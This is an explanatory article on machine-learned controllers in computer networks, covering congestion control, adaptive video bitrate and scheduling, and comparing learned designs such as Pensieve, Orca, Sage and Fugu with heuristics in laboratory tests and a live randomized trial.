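# Lessons from deploying learned controllers in networking infrastructure

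## What these controllers decide, and how they are trained

Since the early 2010s, researchers and companies have given programs produced by machine learning control over parts of computer networks. Their experience is relevant to how far operators should trust AI agents, the programs built on language models that now diagnose and change networks. A learned controller is a program that makes repeated decisions about a running system, using a decision rule that comes at least partly from machine learning. It usually replaces a heuristic, a decision rule that people wrote. Much of the research concerns three tasks: how fast a computer should send data (congestion control), which quality of video a player should download next (adaptive bitrate, or ABR), and which machine should run each piece of work, and when (scheduling). These decisions come too often for a person to check each one.

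### Congestion control

Computers send data over the Internet in small packets. The packets cross several links, and the slowest, the bottleneck, limits the whole transfer. Other people's transfers usually cross the same bottleneck. When packets arrive there faster than the link can carry them, the router in front of it stores the excess in a queue, and when the queue is full the router discards packets. The sender isn't told the bottleneck's capacity or how many others share it, so it has to infer both from acknowledgements, short replies in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. A missing acknowledgement suggests a lost packet and so a full queue. A longer round-trip time (RTT), the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement, suggests that the queue is growing.

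Most algorithms limit the amount of data in flight, meaning data sent but not yet acknowledged. The right size for this limit, called the congestion window, depends on the path. A link of 10 megabits per second (Mbps) with a round-trip time (RTT) of 100 milliseconds holds 1 megabit when full. With less in flight, the link is idle part of the time, and any excess waits in the queue.

Cubic, the default algorithm on Linux, Windows and Apple systems, relies mainly on loss. As Xu, Ha and colleagues set out in *RFC 9438*, the standard that defines it, Cubic cuts its window to 0.7 of its size after a loss and records the size at which the loss happened, W_max. It then grows the window along the curve

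W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max

where t is the time in seconds since growth resumed, C is a constant (normally 0.4) and K is the time the curve needs to climb back to W_max. For example, if the loss happens at a window of 100 packets, Cubic cuts the window to 70, and K works out at about 4.2 seconds. The window regains about 26 of the 30 packets in the first half of that time and the last 4 in the second half. It therefore stays for a while near the size that last filled the link. If no loss follows, growth speeds up again in search of new capacity. On short or slow paths, where this curve would be too timid, Cubic follows the older algorithm Reno.

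Packet loss can be a misleading sign of congestion. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the draft specification of an alternative from Google, describes routers with very short queues, where a brief burst of traffic causes losses although the link is mostly idle. Cubic needs more than 40 seconds between losses to sustain 10,000 Mbps over an RTT of 100 milliseconds, and if 1% of packets are lost it cannot exceed 3 Mbps, whatever the link's capacity. When routers have long queues, loss comes too late, because Cubic keeps filling the queue until a packet is dropped, which delays every packet that joins it.

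BBR works from a model of the path. It multiplies the highest recent delivery rate by the lowest recent RTT to estimate how much data the path holds without a queue. Occasionally it sends a little faster to test for more capacity, then a little slower to drain any queue the test built up. It also lowers its limits when losses pass a threshold. Google now uses the third version for google.com and YouTube, according to *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026). Cubic and BBR are both heuristics, and a learned sender has to outperform them to be worth deploying.

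### Adaptive bitrate

A streaming service stores each video in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp, and cuts every version into chunks of a few seconds. The player downloads one chunk at a time and can switch versions between chunks. Downloaded chunks wait in the playback buffer, which is measured in seconds of video. Playback uses one second of video per second, while the network refills the buffer at an irregular rate. If the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives, the picture freezes, which is called a stall or rebuffering.

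Always choosing the smallest version would prevent most stalls, but the picture would be poor. To choose better, the player needs some estimate of future throughput, the rate at which data actually arrives, which can vary widely. *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation* (Huang, Johari and colleagues, 2014) shows a Netflix session in which throughput ranged from 17 Mbps down to 0.5 Mbps, and about 10% of Netflix sessions varied at least as much. In another session, the player was fetching a 3 Mbps version when capacity fell to 0.35 Mbps. The smallest version needed only 0.235 Mbps, but the player overestimated capacity and did not switch down in time, so the picture froze for 200 seconds.

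Suppose a video player has 5 seconds of video in its buffer and is about to fetch a 2-second chunk. In *Learning in situ*, an experiment with live television streams, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) offered versions from about 0.2 to about 5.5 Mbps. At those bitrates, the smallest version of the chunk contains about 0.4 megabits and the largest about 11. The player's recent downloads ran at 4 Mbps, but throughput may fall to 1.5 Mbps.

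| Chunk | Throughput | Download time | Stall | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 Mbps | 2.75 s | none | 4.25 s |
| Large | 1.5 Mbps | 7.3 s | 2.3 s | 2 s |
| Small | 4 Mbps | 0.1 s | none | 6.9 s |
| Small | 1.5 Mbps | 0.3 s | none | 6.7 s |

Only the small chunk avoids a stall at both throughputs. Buffer-based control (BBA), the method of Huang and colleagues, chooses it without estimating throughput. BBA requests the smallest version while the buffer is at or below a reserve, the largest once the buffer passes a higher threshold, and an intermediate version between the two. With the reserve at 5 seconds and the higher threshold at 15, the player in the example takes the small chunk. With 16 seconds buffered, it would take the large one, and even at 1.5 Mbps nearly 11 seconds would remain afterwards. In the ideal case, the buffer starts to refill before it empties, as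 long as capacity never drops below the rate of the smallest version. In two A/B tests (live comparisons that split users between versions of a system), each with over half a million Netflix users, BBA cut the rate of stalls by 10–20% compared with Netflix's default at the time. However, the buffer level carries little information in the first minutes of a session, so the method needed a simple throughput estimate for that phase.

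*A Control-theoretic approach for dynamic adaptive video streaming over HTTP* (Yin, Jindal and colleagues, 2015) applies model predictive control (MPC) to video. MPC forecasts throughput from the last five downloads and predicts how the buffer would change under different sequences of versions for, say, the next five chunks. It scores each sequence for picture quality, stalls and abrupt changes of quality, requests the first chunk of the best one, and plans again once that chunk arrives. With a forecast of 4 Mbps, MPC would normally request the large chunk in the example. If throughput then fell to 1.5 Mbps, playback would stall for 2.3 seconds. A more cautious variant, RobustMPC, lowers its forecast according to its worst error over the last five chunks. After one recent overestimate of that size, it would plan for about 1.5 Mbps and request the small chunk, but the same caution lowers picture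 quality on connections that fluctuate around a high average.

### Scheduling

A data centre receives a stream of jobs, such as search queries to answer or sales records to add up, and has a limited number of machines to run them on. The scheduler decides which job runs where and when, and its operator usually wants short waits and busy machines. The order of the jobs alone can make a large difference to waiting times. Suppose three jobs that need 10 minutes, 1 minute and 1 minute are waiting for one machine. In that order they finish after 10, 11 and 12 minutes, an average of 11. With the short jobs first, they finish after 1, 2 and 12 minutes, an average of 5. Real schedulers rarely have exact running times in advance, and many jobs consist of steps that have to wait for one another. Putting short jobs first can also leave a long one waiting indefinitely if short ones keep arriving.

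### Three ways to bring in learning

People chose Cubic's 0.7 and the buffer levels at which BBA changes its behaviour. One alternative is to let a neural network take measurements as input and choose the sending rate, video version or machine itself.

A more modest design keeps the classical rule and adds a learned predictor. In Fugu, built by Yan and colleagues, MPC still plans the chunks, but a neural network estimates how likely the various download times are for each possible chunk size. Such a predictor can learn from recordings alone, because they include how long each chunk took to download. Engineers can also check every forecast within seconds. A network that makes decisions has to be trained in an environment that responds to its choices, because recordings don't show what would have happened if the player had picked another version.

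The remaining approach is to learn during operation. The sender tries slightly different rates, scores the results and moves towards the rate that scored better, as PCC Vivace does in congestion control. This approach needs no training data, but it experiments on live traffic.

### Pensieve

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) gave a neural network the whole adaptive bitrate (ABR) decision. Before each chunk, the network receives the throughput and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each available bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left in the video and the bitrate of the last chunk. It outputs a probability for each available bitrate. The test video had six bitrates, from 0.3 to 4.3 Mbps.

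Pensieve learns by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The program observes the current state, chooses a version, receives a numerical reward for that chunk, observes the new state, and so on. The reward stands in for what the operator wants. Here it follows a formula for the viewer's quality of experience (QoE) that the earlier work on MPC had also used:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

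Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into a quality score, Tₙ is the stall time in seconds, and μ is the penalty for one second of stall. The last term penalizes every change in quality between chunks. In the simplest of the three variants that Mao and his co-authors tried, the quality score is the bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so one second of stall cancels out the quality score of one chunk at the top bitrate. Another variant, for viewers who strongly prefer high definition, gives high-definition chunks 12 to 20 points and all others 1 to 3.

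The choice of formula matters because a formula can favor a stall over a drop in quality, whether or not viewers do. Take the player from the table, with throughput steady at 4 Mbps and five chunks to fetch. A large chunk takes 0.75 seconds longer to download than to play, and fetching five of them ends in a 0.75-second stall. Under the simple formula, this plan gets 27.5 for quality and loses 3.2 for the stall, for a total of 24.3. Making the fifth chunk small would prevent the stall, but that plan gets 22.2 for quality and loses 5.3 for the drop in quality, for a total of 16.9. If only these two versions of each chunk are available, a controller that maximizes this reward will let the video stall.

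Training changes the network's parameters, θ, a little at a time:

θ ← θ + α Σ ∇ log π(s, a) · A(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing version a in state s, and ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that choice more likely. The advantage, A(s, a), measures how much better the choice turned out than the average expected from that state. A second neural network, used only in training, estimates that average. Each update makes a choice more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the constant α sets the size of the step. An extra term rewards varied choices, strongly at first and less later, so that training does not settle too early on a mediocre rule.

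Training on real downloads would be very slow, so Pensieve trained in a simulator, a program that computes how a network would behave. For each chunk, the simulator reads a trace, a recording of how a connection's capacity varied over time, and works out the download time. It subtracts that time from the buffer, records a stall if the buffer runs out, and adds the new chunk, much as in the table above. It simulated 100 hours of video in 10 minutes, and a full training run took about 4 hours. The traces came from American broadband lines and from mobile devices on Norwegian buses, trains and other transport. Mao and colleagues prepared 1,000 traces of 320 seconds from each collection, leaving out connections on which the choice would have been trivial, and trained on 80% of them.

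They tested on the other 20% with an emulator, which sends real traffic through an artificially shaped link. In 2017 they reported that Pensieve equalled or beat the best existing algorithm under every condition, with average QoE 12–25% higher. Much of the gain came from shorter stalls. A version trained only on artificial traces still outscored RobustMPC. Pensieve also performed best on three real connections: a mobile network, a coffee shop's WiFi and a link between Shanghai and Boston.

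The evidence that Pensieve gives a gain in the laboratory is good, since both MPC variants optimized the same QoE formula as Pensieve. The evidence is weaker for the Internet at large. The test traces came from the same two collections as the training traces, and each algorithm played one three-minute video ten times on each real connection, which is very little data for measuring rare events such as stalls. In a later randomized trial with live viewers, Pensieve did not outperform BBA.

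### Why a network is a hard place to learn

A player or sender measures only its own traffic, which Yan and colleagues call "a noisy sliver" of what is going on. When throughput drops from 4 to 1.5 Mbps, the cause may be interference on the home WiFi, a busy link, an overloaded video server or anti-virus software on the viewer's computer. The first measurements can look the same whether the problem lasts a second or all evening.

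The controller's own choices also affect what it measures next. When the buffer is full, the player pauses its requests, and the sender may restart slowly afterwards. Small chunks then finish downloading before the transfer reaches full speed. Mao and colleagues confirmed this on an emulated 6 Mbps link, where a player that kept requesting low bitrates measured lower throughput than one that requested high bitrates. Their simulator assumed that every download used the full capacity in the trace, and they had to turn off the slow restart on the video server to make that true. With the server's usual setting, the network would have behaved differently from the one Pensieve was trained on.

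Network conditions are also heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases account for a large share of the total. A few terrible sessions can contain much of the stall time, and a small set of traces may include none of them. The reward also depends partly on chance. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on Facebook's video platform, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out that the same choice earns a high reward if the connection then improves and a low one if it gets worse. To correct for this, they replayed the same trace many times and compared each choice with the average result on that trace. This method requires a simulator, because nobody can rerun the same minute of a live connection.

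Replayed traces have another limit, which is most serious for congestion control. The capacity in a trace is fixed, so the controller never takes capacity from other senders during training. On a real bottleneck it does, and the other senders adjust. The effect can be extreme even between heuristics. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues tested BBR's third version against Cubic with explicit congestion notification enabled, which lets routers mark packets to warn of congestion. A single BBR transfer took more than 99% of the bandwidth while competing with five Cubic transfers.

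The mix of algorithms on the Internet changes too. *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019) found BBR on 22% of the popular websites whose algorithm it could identify, three years after BBR's release, and estimated that BBR already carried more than 40% of Internet traffic. A sender trained only against Cubic in 2016 would have been competing with very different traffic by 2019.

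## Laboratory tests of learned congestion control

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the network a learned sender runs on and change one condition at a time. Since 2013, such tests have fairly consistently shown that learned senders often outperform Cubic on networks that resemble their training conditions, but that their performance can drop sharply on networks that don't. Researchers use "generalization" to mean how well a controller performs under conditions that differ from those of its training.

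### Rules computed from assumptions

In 2013 Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina*, introduced Remy, a program that generates congestion-control rules. The designer gives Remy a range of networks, a pattern of traffic and an objective:

log(throughput) − δ log(delay)

Remy searches for rules that maximize this score summed over all senders. The constant δ sets how much delay matters relative to throughput. The logarithm favors sharing, because halving one sender's throughput raises the total only if another's more than doubles.

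A sender that uses Remy's rules tracks three numbers: the average gap between recent acknowledgements, the average gap between the sending times of the acknowledged packets, and the latest RTT divided by the lowest so far. Each acknowledgement updates these numbers, and the sender looks up the matching action in a table. The action multiplies the congestion window by some factor, adds or subtracts a few packets, and sets a minimum time between packets.

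Remy builds the table starting from a single rule that covers every situation. It simulates that rule on at least 16 networks drawn from the range the designer specified, tries about 100 changes to the action, keeps the best, and repeats until no change helps. Occasionally it splits the most-used rule into eight, which adds detail for common situations. Once computed, a table stays fixed. The general-purpose tables had between 162 and 204 rules and took a few hours to compute on large servers.

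Winstein and Balakrishnan computed these tables for links of 10–20 Mbps, RTTs of 100–200 milliseconds and up to 16 senders. On a simulated link within that range, with eight senders, one table gave 1.7 times Cubic's median throughput and cut the median queueing delay by a factor of 3.4. They then replayed a recording of Verizon's mobile network, where capacity varied between 0 and 50 Mbps and the RTT was only 50 milliseconds. With four senders, the same table still beat Cubic, but by a smaller margin, giving 1.2 times the throughput and cutting the delay by a factor of 1.7.

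Two more tables were used to isolate the effect of the design assumptions. One was designed for a link of exactly 15 Mbps, the other for any speed from 4.7 to 47 Mbps. The narrow table scored best at 15 Mbps, but its score fell quickly at lower or higher speeds. The wide table scored somewhat lower at 15 Mbps but beat Cubic over almost its whole design range, even when routers assisted Cubic. Its performance also deteriorated outside that range. Winstein and Balakrishnan did not clearly understand why the rules worked, and knew no way to predict how they would respond to unexpected inputs, short of exhaustive testing.

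### When the assumptions are wrong

A year later Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, used Remy to test which wrong assumptions about the network hurt performance most. Wrong assumptions about link speed were fairly harmless, provided that the training range was wide. They computed one set of rules for 22–44 Mbps and another for 1–1,000 Mbps, and compared the two at 22–44 Mbps. The wide-range rules came within 3% of the narrow rules' throughput, but their queueing delay was 46% higher. The wide-range rules also matched or outperformed Cubic over their full range, while the narrow rules performed worse outside 22–44 Mbps.

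A little variety in the RTTs used for training was enough to make the rules work over a wider range of delays. Rules computed for an RTT of exactly 150 milliseconds worked well from 50 to 250 milliseconds but failed badly below 50. Rules computed for RTTs of 145 to 155 milliseconds worked from 1 to 300 milliseconds.

Designing rules for different numbers of senders involved a trade-off. A 15 Mbps path with an RTT of 150 milliseconds holds about 188 packets of 1,500 bytes. Two senders can have windows of about 94 packets each, but 100 senders have room for fewer than two packets each. A rule that jumps towards 90 packets whenever the link seems free suits two senders, but 100 senders following it would put 9,000 packets onto the path. In the simulations, when 100 senders used rules computed for one or two, queues grew very long or, where the router had limited space, retransmissions outnumbered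 first transmissions. Rules computed for up to 100 senders came close to the ideal over most of that range, but they left capacity unused when only a few senders were active.

Performance also depended on whether the rules' assumptions about competing senders were correct. Some rules assumed that every other sender used the same rules. When that was true, they caused 55% less queueing delay than rules that allowed for a conventional competitor. When they shared a 10 Mbps link with NewReno, a version of Reno, they got less than a fair share. On that link, the rules that allowed for such a competitor had 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay.

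### Aurora, Orca and Sage

Later designs replaced Remy's table with a neural network and its search with reinforcement learning. In Aurora, the subject of *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018), the neural network directly raises or lowers the sending rate based on recent measurements of the connection. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. It trains in a purpose-built simulator. The paper justifies learning by arguing that existing algorithms adapt poorly to changing conditions, such as a link whose capacity switches between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds.

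That example involves a single transfer. As Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) point out in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Aurora's original experiments also sent one transfer over one path, so they could not test how a sender shares a link. In an earlier study, the same researchers let Aurora senders compete and found that an Aurora sender aggressively filled the link at the expense of other transfers, including those from other Aurora senders.

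Orca keeps Cubic and adds a neural network that corrects it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

In Orca, Cubic updates the congestion window with every acknowledgement. At longer intervals, a neural network chooses a number between −1 and 1 that determines how much to scale the window, from a quarter of its size to four times its size. If Cubic proposes 100 packets, Orca can use anything from 25 to 400. The reward is calculated by subtracting a penalty for loss from throughput and dividing the result by delay. Training scales this reward by the best values observed so far.

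Orca can still make bad decisions even though it runs on top of Cubic. Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to Orca's delay measurements, and Orca then kept its window small and left much of the link idle even when delay was low. In another test, without added errors, Cubic proposed a window of more than 100 packets, but the neural network kept cutting it to below 50. The tests used hand-made traces, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Such failures are one reason researchers have tried to prove limits on the behavior of Aurora and Orca.

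Sage learns from recordings of heuristics such as Cubic, the second version of BBR, and Vegas, which slows down when delay rises. Some recordings cover single transfers under changing conditions, and others cover competition with Cubic. The recordings cover many heuristics, so they include different choices made under similar conditions. Training favors the choices that led to high rewards, and part of the reward measures how fairly the recorded sender shared the link with Cubic. This method avoids experiments on a network during training, but the recordings contain little guidance for situations that none of the heuristics handled well.

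### Tests on real paths

Most of these results came from simulators and emulators. But Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018) built *Pantheon*, a public platform that tested more than a dozen algorithms on real Internet paths, both wired and cellular, between places as far apart as Colombia, Nepal and Australia. The algorithms took turns on each path, for ten rounds if it was wired and three if it was cellular, so that no algorithm had all its runs when network conditions were good or bad.

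In more than a year of tests, no algorithm was best on every path. On a path from Brazil to a cellular modem in Colombia, PCC, the predecessor of PCC Vivace, reached about 80% of the best throughput, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. On a cellular path within California, it reached only 52% of the best throughput but had the lowest delay. When the test from Brazil to Colombia was repeated two days later, PCC and Cubic performed about equally, although they had clearly differed the first time. Reversing the direction of a path also changed the ranking.

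Three PCC transfers between Tokyo and Sydney split their combined throughput 32:4:1, so one took 86%. This seemed to contradict the fairness that PCC's developers had reported. A result from a few real paths can therefore depend on the choice of path, the direction and the day. Nobody controls the other traffic on a real path, so it is also hard to determine why an algorithm did well or badly there.

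### Six algorithms under the same conditions

Mazilu and colleagues used an emulator to compare two heuristics, Cubic and BBRv3, with four learned senders: Orca, Sage, PCC Vivace and Astraea. Astraea is a newer reinforcement learning (RL) design whose developers trained several senders together and included fairness in the reward. For the three RL designs, Orca, Sage and Astraea, the team used the developers' published models. They ran each basic experiment five times and measured 6,270 transfers over 404 hours in total.

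Most tests used a 100 Mbps link and round-trip times from 20 to 200 milliseconds. The router's queue could hold 0.2, 1 or 4 times as much data as the path itself (a short, medium or long queue).

In the basic fairness test, two transfers using the same algorithm shared the link, and the second started a quarter of the way through the first's run. With a medium queue, one Orca transfer consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other, a much less even split than Cubic's. Sage usually divided the link evenly but was slow to do so, taking 110 seconds in one test. With a short queue, which was outside Sage's training range, its split was less even and varied more from run to run.

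Including fairness in Astraea's reward worked, but mainly within the conditions of its training, which covered RTTs of up to 140 milliseconds and links of 40–100 Mbps. Within those ranges, its transfers shared the link very evenly, and outside them less so. When four Astraea transfers joined one after another at an RTT of 200 milliseconds, their rates settled quickly, but the first transfer kept far more bandwidth than the later ones. In a test of two transfers with different RTTs, Astraea gave both nearly equal throughput, even when one RTT was 20 milliseconds and the other 200. With PCC Vivace, the sender with the shorter RTT took most of the link because Vivace updates its rate once per round trip, so that sender adjusted more often.

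To measure how quickly the algorithms react to changes, Mazilu and colleagues ran a single transfer for 300 seconds and changed the link every 10 seconds, drawing the capacity at random from 1–100 Mbps and the RTT from 20–200 milliseconds. Over 50 such runs, Cubic made the best use of the link, with BBRv3 close behind. PCC Vivace did much worse than both. Astraea achieved less than half the possible throughput, and Sage did worst.

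The RL designs Orca and Astraea failed because they use the lowest RTT measured so far as their baseline. If a route change raises the RTT from 20 to 200 milliseconds, they treat the extra 180 milliseconds as a sign of congestion and slow down, even though the queue may be empty. Sage, also an RL design, failed because its training recordings included capacity changes in fixed steps but no RTT changes.

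When up to 5% of packets were lost at random, not because of congestion, and the RTT stayed constant, the RL designs Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better than in the previous test. PCC Vivace did better than all three. Cubic's rate fell, as it does after any loss, and BBRv3's collapsed because the losses exceeded its 2% threshold. In another test with four transfers, Sage and Astraea kept queueing delay low while using most of the link, whereas Cubic and BBRv3 built up long queues.

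Overall, the learned senders had strengths in the conditions their designers had planned for. Remy's rules coped with a thousandfold range of link speeds because their training covered it, while Orca had trouble with speeds even slightly above its training range. A newer design, Jury, keeps throughput out of the neural network's inputs so that its decisions depend less on link speed. Jury's developers report good results far beyond the training range.

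### Sharing with other people's traffic

A new sender has to share links with people who did not choose it. If it takes more than its share of bandwidth, a company may measure faster downloads for its own users while other people's video calls get worse, and the company will not see the damage in its own data. If it takes too little, its users have no reason to keep it. Vegas performs well when it shares a link only with other Vegas senders, but more aggressive algorithms take bandwidth from it, which has limited its adoption.

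Mazilu and colleagues therefore let each algorithm compete with Cubic. These were the results for one transfer against one Cubic transfer at an RTT of 100 milliseconds:

| Algorithm | Short queue | Medium queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, starting first | Orca takes most | Orca takes most | Shares swing around equal |
| Orca, starting second | Orca takes most | Nearly equal | Cubic takes almost all |
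| Sage | Cubic takes most, slowly | Cubic takes almost all | Cubic takes almost all |
| Astraea | Closer to equal | Cubic takes most | Cubic takes most |
| PCC Vivace | Cubic takes most | Cubic takes most | Cubic takes most |
| BBRv3 | BBRv3 takes almost all | BBRv3 takes almost all | Nearly equal |

Cubic fills the queue, and Astraea's reward penalizes the resulting delay, so Astraea keeps reducing its window while Cubic takes over the link. Orca's results depend on whether it starts before Cubic, because it never measures the true minimum RTT if Cubic has already filled the queue.

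The results also changed with the number of competitors. When one Orca transfer competed with several Cubic transfers, with a short queue and an RTT of 30 milliseconds, it got nearly 100 times the throughput of the average Cubic transfer. Astraea got at least 10 times as much, and Sage got between 1 and 100 times as much, depending on the run. BBRv3, which is not learned, was also unfair (last row of the table), but an engineer can usually trace its behavior to a particular rule.

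Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* that major content providers widely adopted the first version of BBR even as researchers kept finding that it treated other traffic unfairly. Google developed two further versions, partly to fix this. BBRv3 must now coexist better with Cubic before it can become an Internet Engineering Task Force standard.

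Ware and colleagues also found that researchers test fairness inconsistently. Experiments last from 10 seconds to 10 minutes, and papers use different measures. A common one is Jain's index, which equals 1 when all transfers get the same throughput. In two experiments, each with three BBR transfers and one Cubic transfer, the index was 0.8, although Cubic dominated one link and BBR dominated the other.

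They propose a measure called relative harm:

relative harm = (T_alone − T_shared) / T_alone − (1 − N / (N + M))

T_alone is the throughput of the existing transfers without the newcomers, T_shared is their throughput with them, N is the number of existing transfers, and M is the number of newcomers. The last term is the loss expected under equal sharing. If a Cubic transfer falls from 100 to 30 Mbps when one other transfer joins, it loses 70% of its throughput rather than the 50% expected under equal sharing, so the relative harm is 0.2. A negative value means the existing transfers kept more than an equal share.

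The length of the test can change the conclusion. When one Cubic transfer and two BBRv3 transfers shared a 200 Mbps link, an equal share would have been about 67 Mbps each. Cubic averaged 22.7 Mbps over the full three minutes, more than five times the 4.2 Mbps it averaged once the rates had settled.

Ware and colleagues ran these experiments with heuristics, but tests of learned senders have similar weaknesses. Sage's developers showed one Sage transfer and one Cubic transfer sharing a link fairly under one combination of settings. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result, then found very unequal shares under most other settings. Astraea's developers reported almost perfect fairness, but their configuration files suggest that the emulated router was dividing the link evenly. Without that help, Astraea's fairness was still good within its training range, but further from perfect.

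### How closely a test matches a real path

Controlled tests are good at finding causes. If only the queue length changes and Orca goes from taking most of the link's bandwidth to getting almost none, the change in queue length caused the drop. Other researchers can also repeat the experiment. Mazilu and colleagues reran their earlier tests of Orca on different hardware, and all but one of the results matched the originals.

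Laboratory work alone cannot determine which conditions to test. A link whose capacity and RTT jump at random every 10 seconds is a severe test. It may be relevant to satellite networks, where the RTT changes often, but it has little relevance to a stable home connection. To judge how much Sage's poor result matters, operators would need to know how often the RTT changes on their own paths.

Yan and colleagues tried to close this gap by fitting emulators to real paths. They ran several algorithms on a path, then searched for emulator settings that reproduced each algorithm's throughput and delay. For a wired path to China, the average error was 212% when they set only the link speed, 190% when they also set the delay, 32% when they added the queue size, and 18% when they added random loss. Across the paths they tried, the average error was about 17%.

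They then trained a neural network called Indigo in these emulators and in simpler ones. Because they knew each emulated link's settings, they could calculate a nearly ideal window and train Indigo to move towards it. On real wired paths from Mexico to California and from Brazil to Colombia, Indigo had one of the best combinations of throughput and delay. A version trained without the fitted emulators did worse, so realistic training conditions helped, at least on a few paths and for single transfers. But for video, the algorithms ranked differently in emulators than in tests with live viewers.

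## A randomized trial of video algorithms on live viewers

That comparison used live viewers of Puffer, a free television website that Yan and colleagues built at Stanford University to test adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithms. In 2019 they ran a randomized controlled trial of Pensieve, Fugu and three heuristics on the site. Pensieve did not outperform BBA, the simple rule based on the buffer level, while Fugu outperformed almost everything, though later experiments have changed part of these results.

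### How the trial worked

An antenna at Stanford picks up six local channels, which US law allows a nonprofit to retransmit without charge. The team chose live television because it would attract many people on many kinds of internet connection. They bought ads on Google and Reddit for phrases such as "live tv", and paid some viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

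When a viewer opened the player, the server picked an algorithm at random and kept it for the whole visit, even if the viewer changed channels. Viewers accept Stanford University's *Terms of Participation*, so they know that the site experiments with algorithms while they watch, but they don't know which algorithm they have. Random assignment gives every algorithm a similar mix of fast and slow connections, so if one does better by more than chance would explain, the algorithm is the likely cause.

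The main comparison covered about eight months between January and October 2019. The team left out streams (viewings of a single channel) that lasted less than four seconds, which were more than half of the total. That left 637,189 streams with 13.1 years of video:

| Algorithm | Average time on site (minutes) | Picture quality (dB) | Time stalled | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
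| RobustMPC | 31.0 | 16.01 | 0.12% | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 33.6 | 16.64 | 0.13% | 0.74 |
| Pensieve | 31.6 | 16.26 | 0.17% | 1.05 |
| BBA | 32.1 | 16.56 | 0.19% | 1.11 |
| MPC | 30.8 | 16.61 | 0.22% | 0.79 |

Picture quality here means structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original. The decibel (dB) scale spreads out small differences between high-quality pictures. On the raw scale, where a perfect copy scores 1, Fugu's 16.64 dB is about 0.978 and Pensieve's 16.26 dB is about 0.976.

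Viewers with BBA spent about 7 seconds per hour waiting for stalled video, compared with a little under 5 for viewers with Fugu. Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture quality was lower. RobustMPC stalled least and had the worst picture, consistent with its cautious forecasts. Fugu had the best and steadiest picture, and only RobustMPC stalled less.

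Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer on average. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the whole difference came from the roughly 4% of sessions that lasted more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues could not explain why.

### How Fugu decides

Fugu's neural network predicts download times, and the classical planner from MPC makes the decision. The network's inputs are the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and statistics from the server's congestion control, such as the RTT and the amount of data in flight. Its output is a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, most of them half a second wide. The planner then looks five chunks ahead and maximizes the expected total of this score:

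QoE = Q − λ |Q − Q_previous| − μ · max(T − B, 0)

Q is the chunk's SSIM in decibels, Q_previous is the previous chunk's SSIM, T is the download time and B is the seconds of video in the buffer, so the last term is the length of any stall. The team set λ to 1 and μ to 100, and gave both MPC variants the same formula.

The probabilities matter because stalls are rare but heavily penalized. In the earlier example, a player has 5 seconds in its buffer, and the large chunk takes 2.75 seconds to download at 4 Mbps and 7.3 seconds at 1.5 Mbps. If the predictor gives the slow case a probability of 10%, the expected stall is 0.23 seconds, which carries a penalty of 23 points. If the large chunk looks 6 dB better than the small one, it gains 6 points for quality and at most 6 more for avoiding a change, so the planner chooses the small chunk. If the predictor reported only the most likely time, 2.75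 seconds, the planner would expect no stall.

Yan and colleagues tested such a version on live viewers, and it stalled five times as much as the normal Fugu without a significant gain in picture quality. The test covered only 39 days of video, but a fivefold difference is large enough to show up in a small sample. A version with a linear model in place of the neural network stalled 2.5 times as much as the normal Fugu. A network that predicted throughput without using chunk size was also much less accurate than one that used it.

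The congestion-control statistics also let Fugu start a session with better picture quality than the other algorithms, because the statistics are available as soon as the connection opens, before any video has arrived.

### Where the training data came from

The team trained Fugu in situ, on data from the place where it would run. Every day, they retrained its predictor on downloads that Puffer had recorded over the previous two weeks. They then ran several experiments to find out how much this mattered.

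The researchers trained a second copy of Fugu in an emulator that replayed traces from American broadband lines, much as Pensieve's developers had done. On live viewers in early 2019, this copy did far worse than the normal Fugu and every other algorithm in the test. The two copies had the same design, so the training data almost certainly caused the difference.

The emulator also poorly predicted how the other algorithms would rank. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least and MPC had the best picture quality, but with live viewers, BBA matched or outperformed both.

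Retraining Pensieve on traces from real Puffer sessions improved its performance, but it was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. The original traces may have been a poor match for Puffer, where connection speeds were distributed very differently from those in the broadband collection. Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve in response to reviewers and tested it for a month in early 2020, in a comparison that covered 3.8 years of video.

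Better traces therefore helped but were not enough. A replayed trace leaves out changes in RTT, competing traffic and the effect of a chunk's size on its throughput. Fugu's predictor learned from the download times of actual chunks, which include these effects.

### Retraining

Yan and colleagues found no benefit from retraining Fugu's predictor daily, even though networks change. They compared the daily-retrained Fugu with copies trained in February, March, April and May 2019 and then left unchanged. The comparison covered 10.7 years of video, and the oldest copy was 11 months old by the end of the test.

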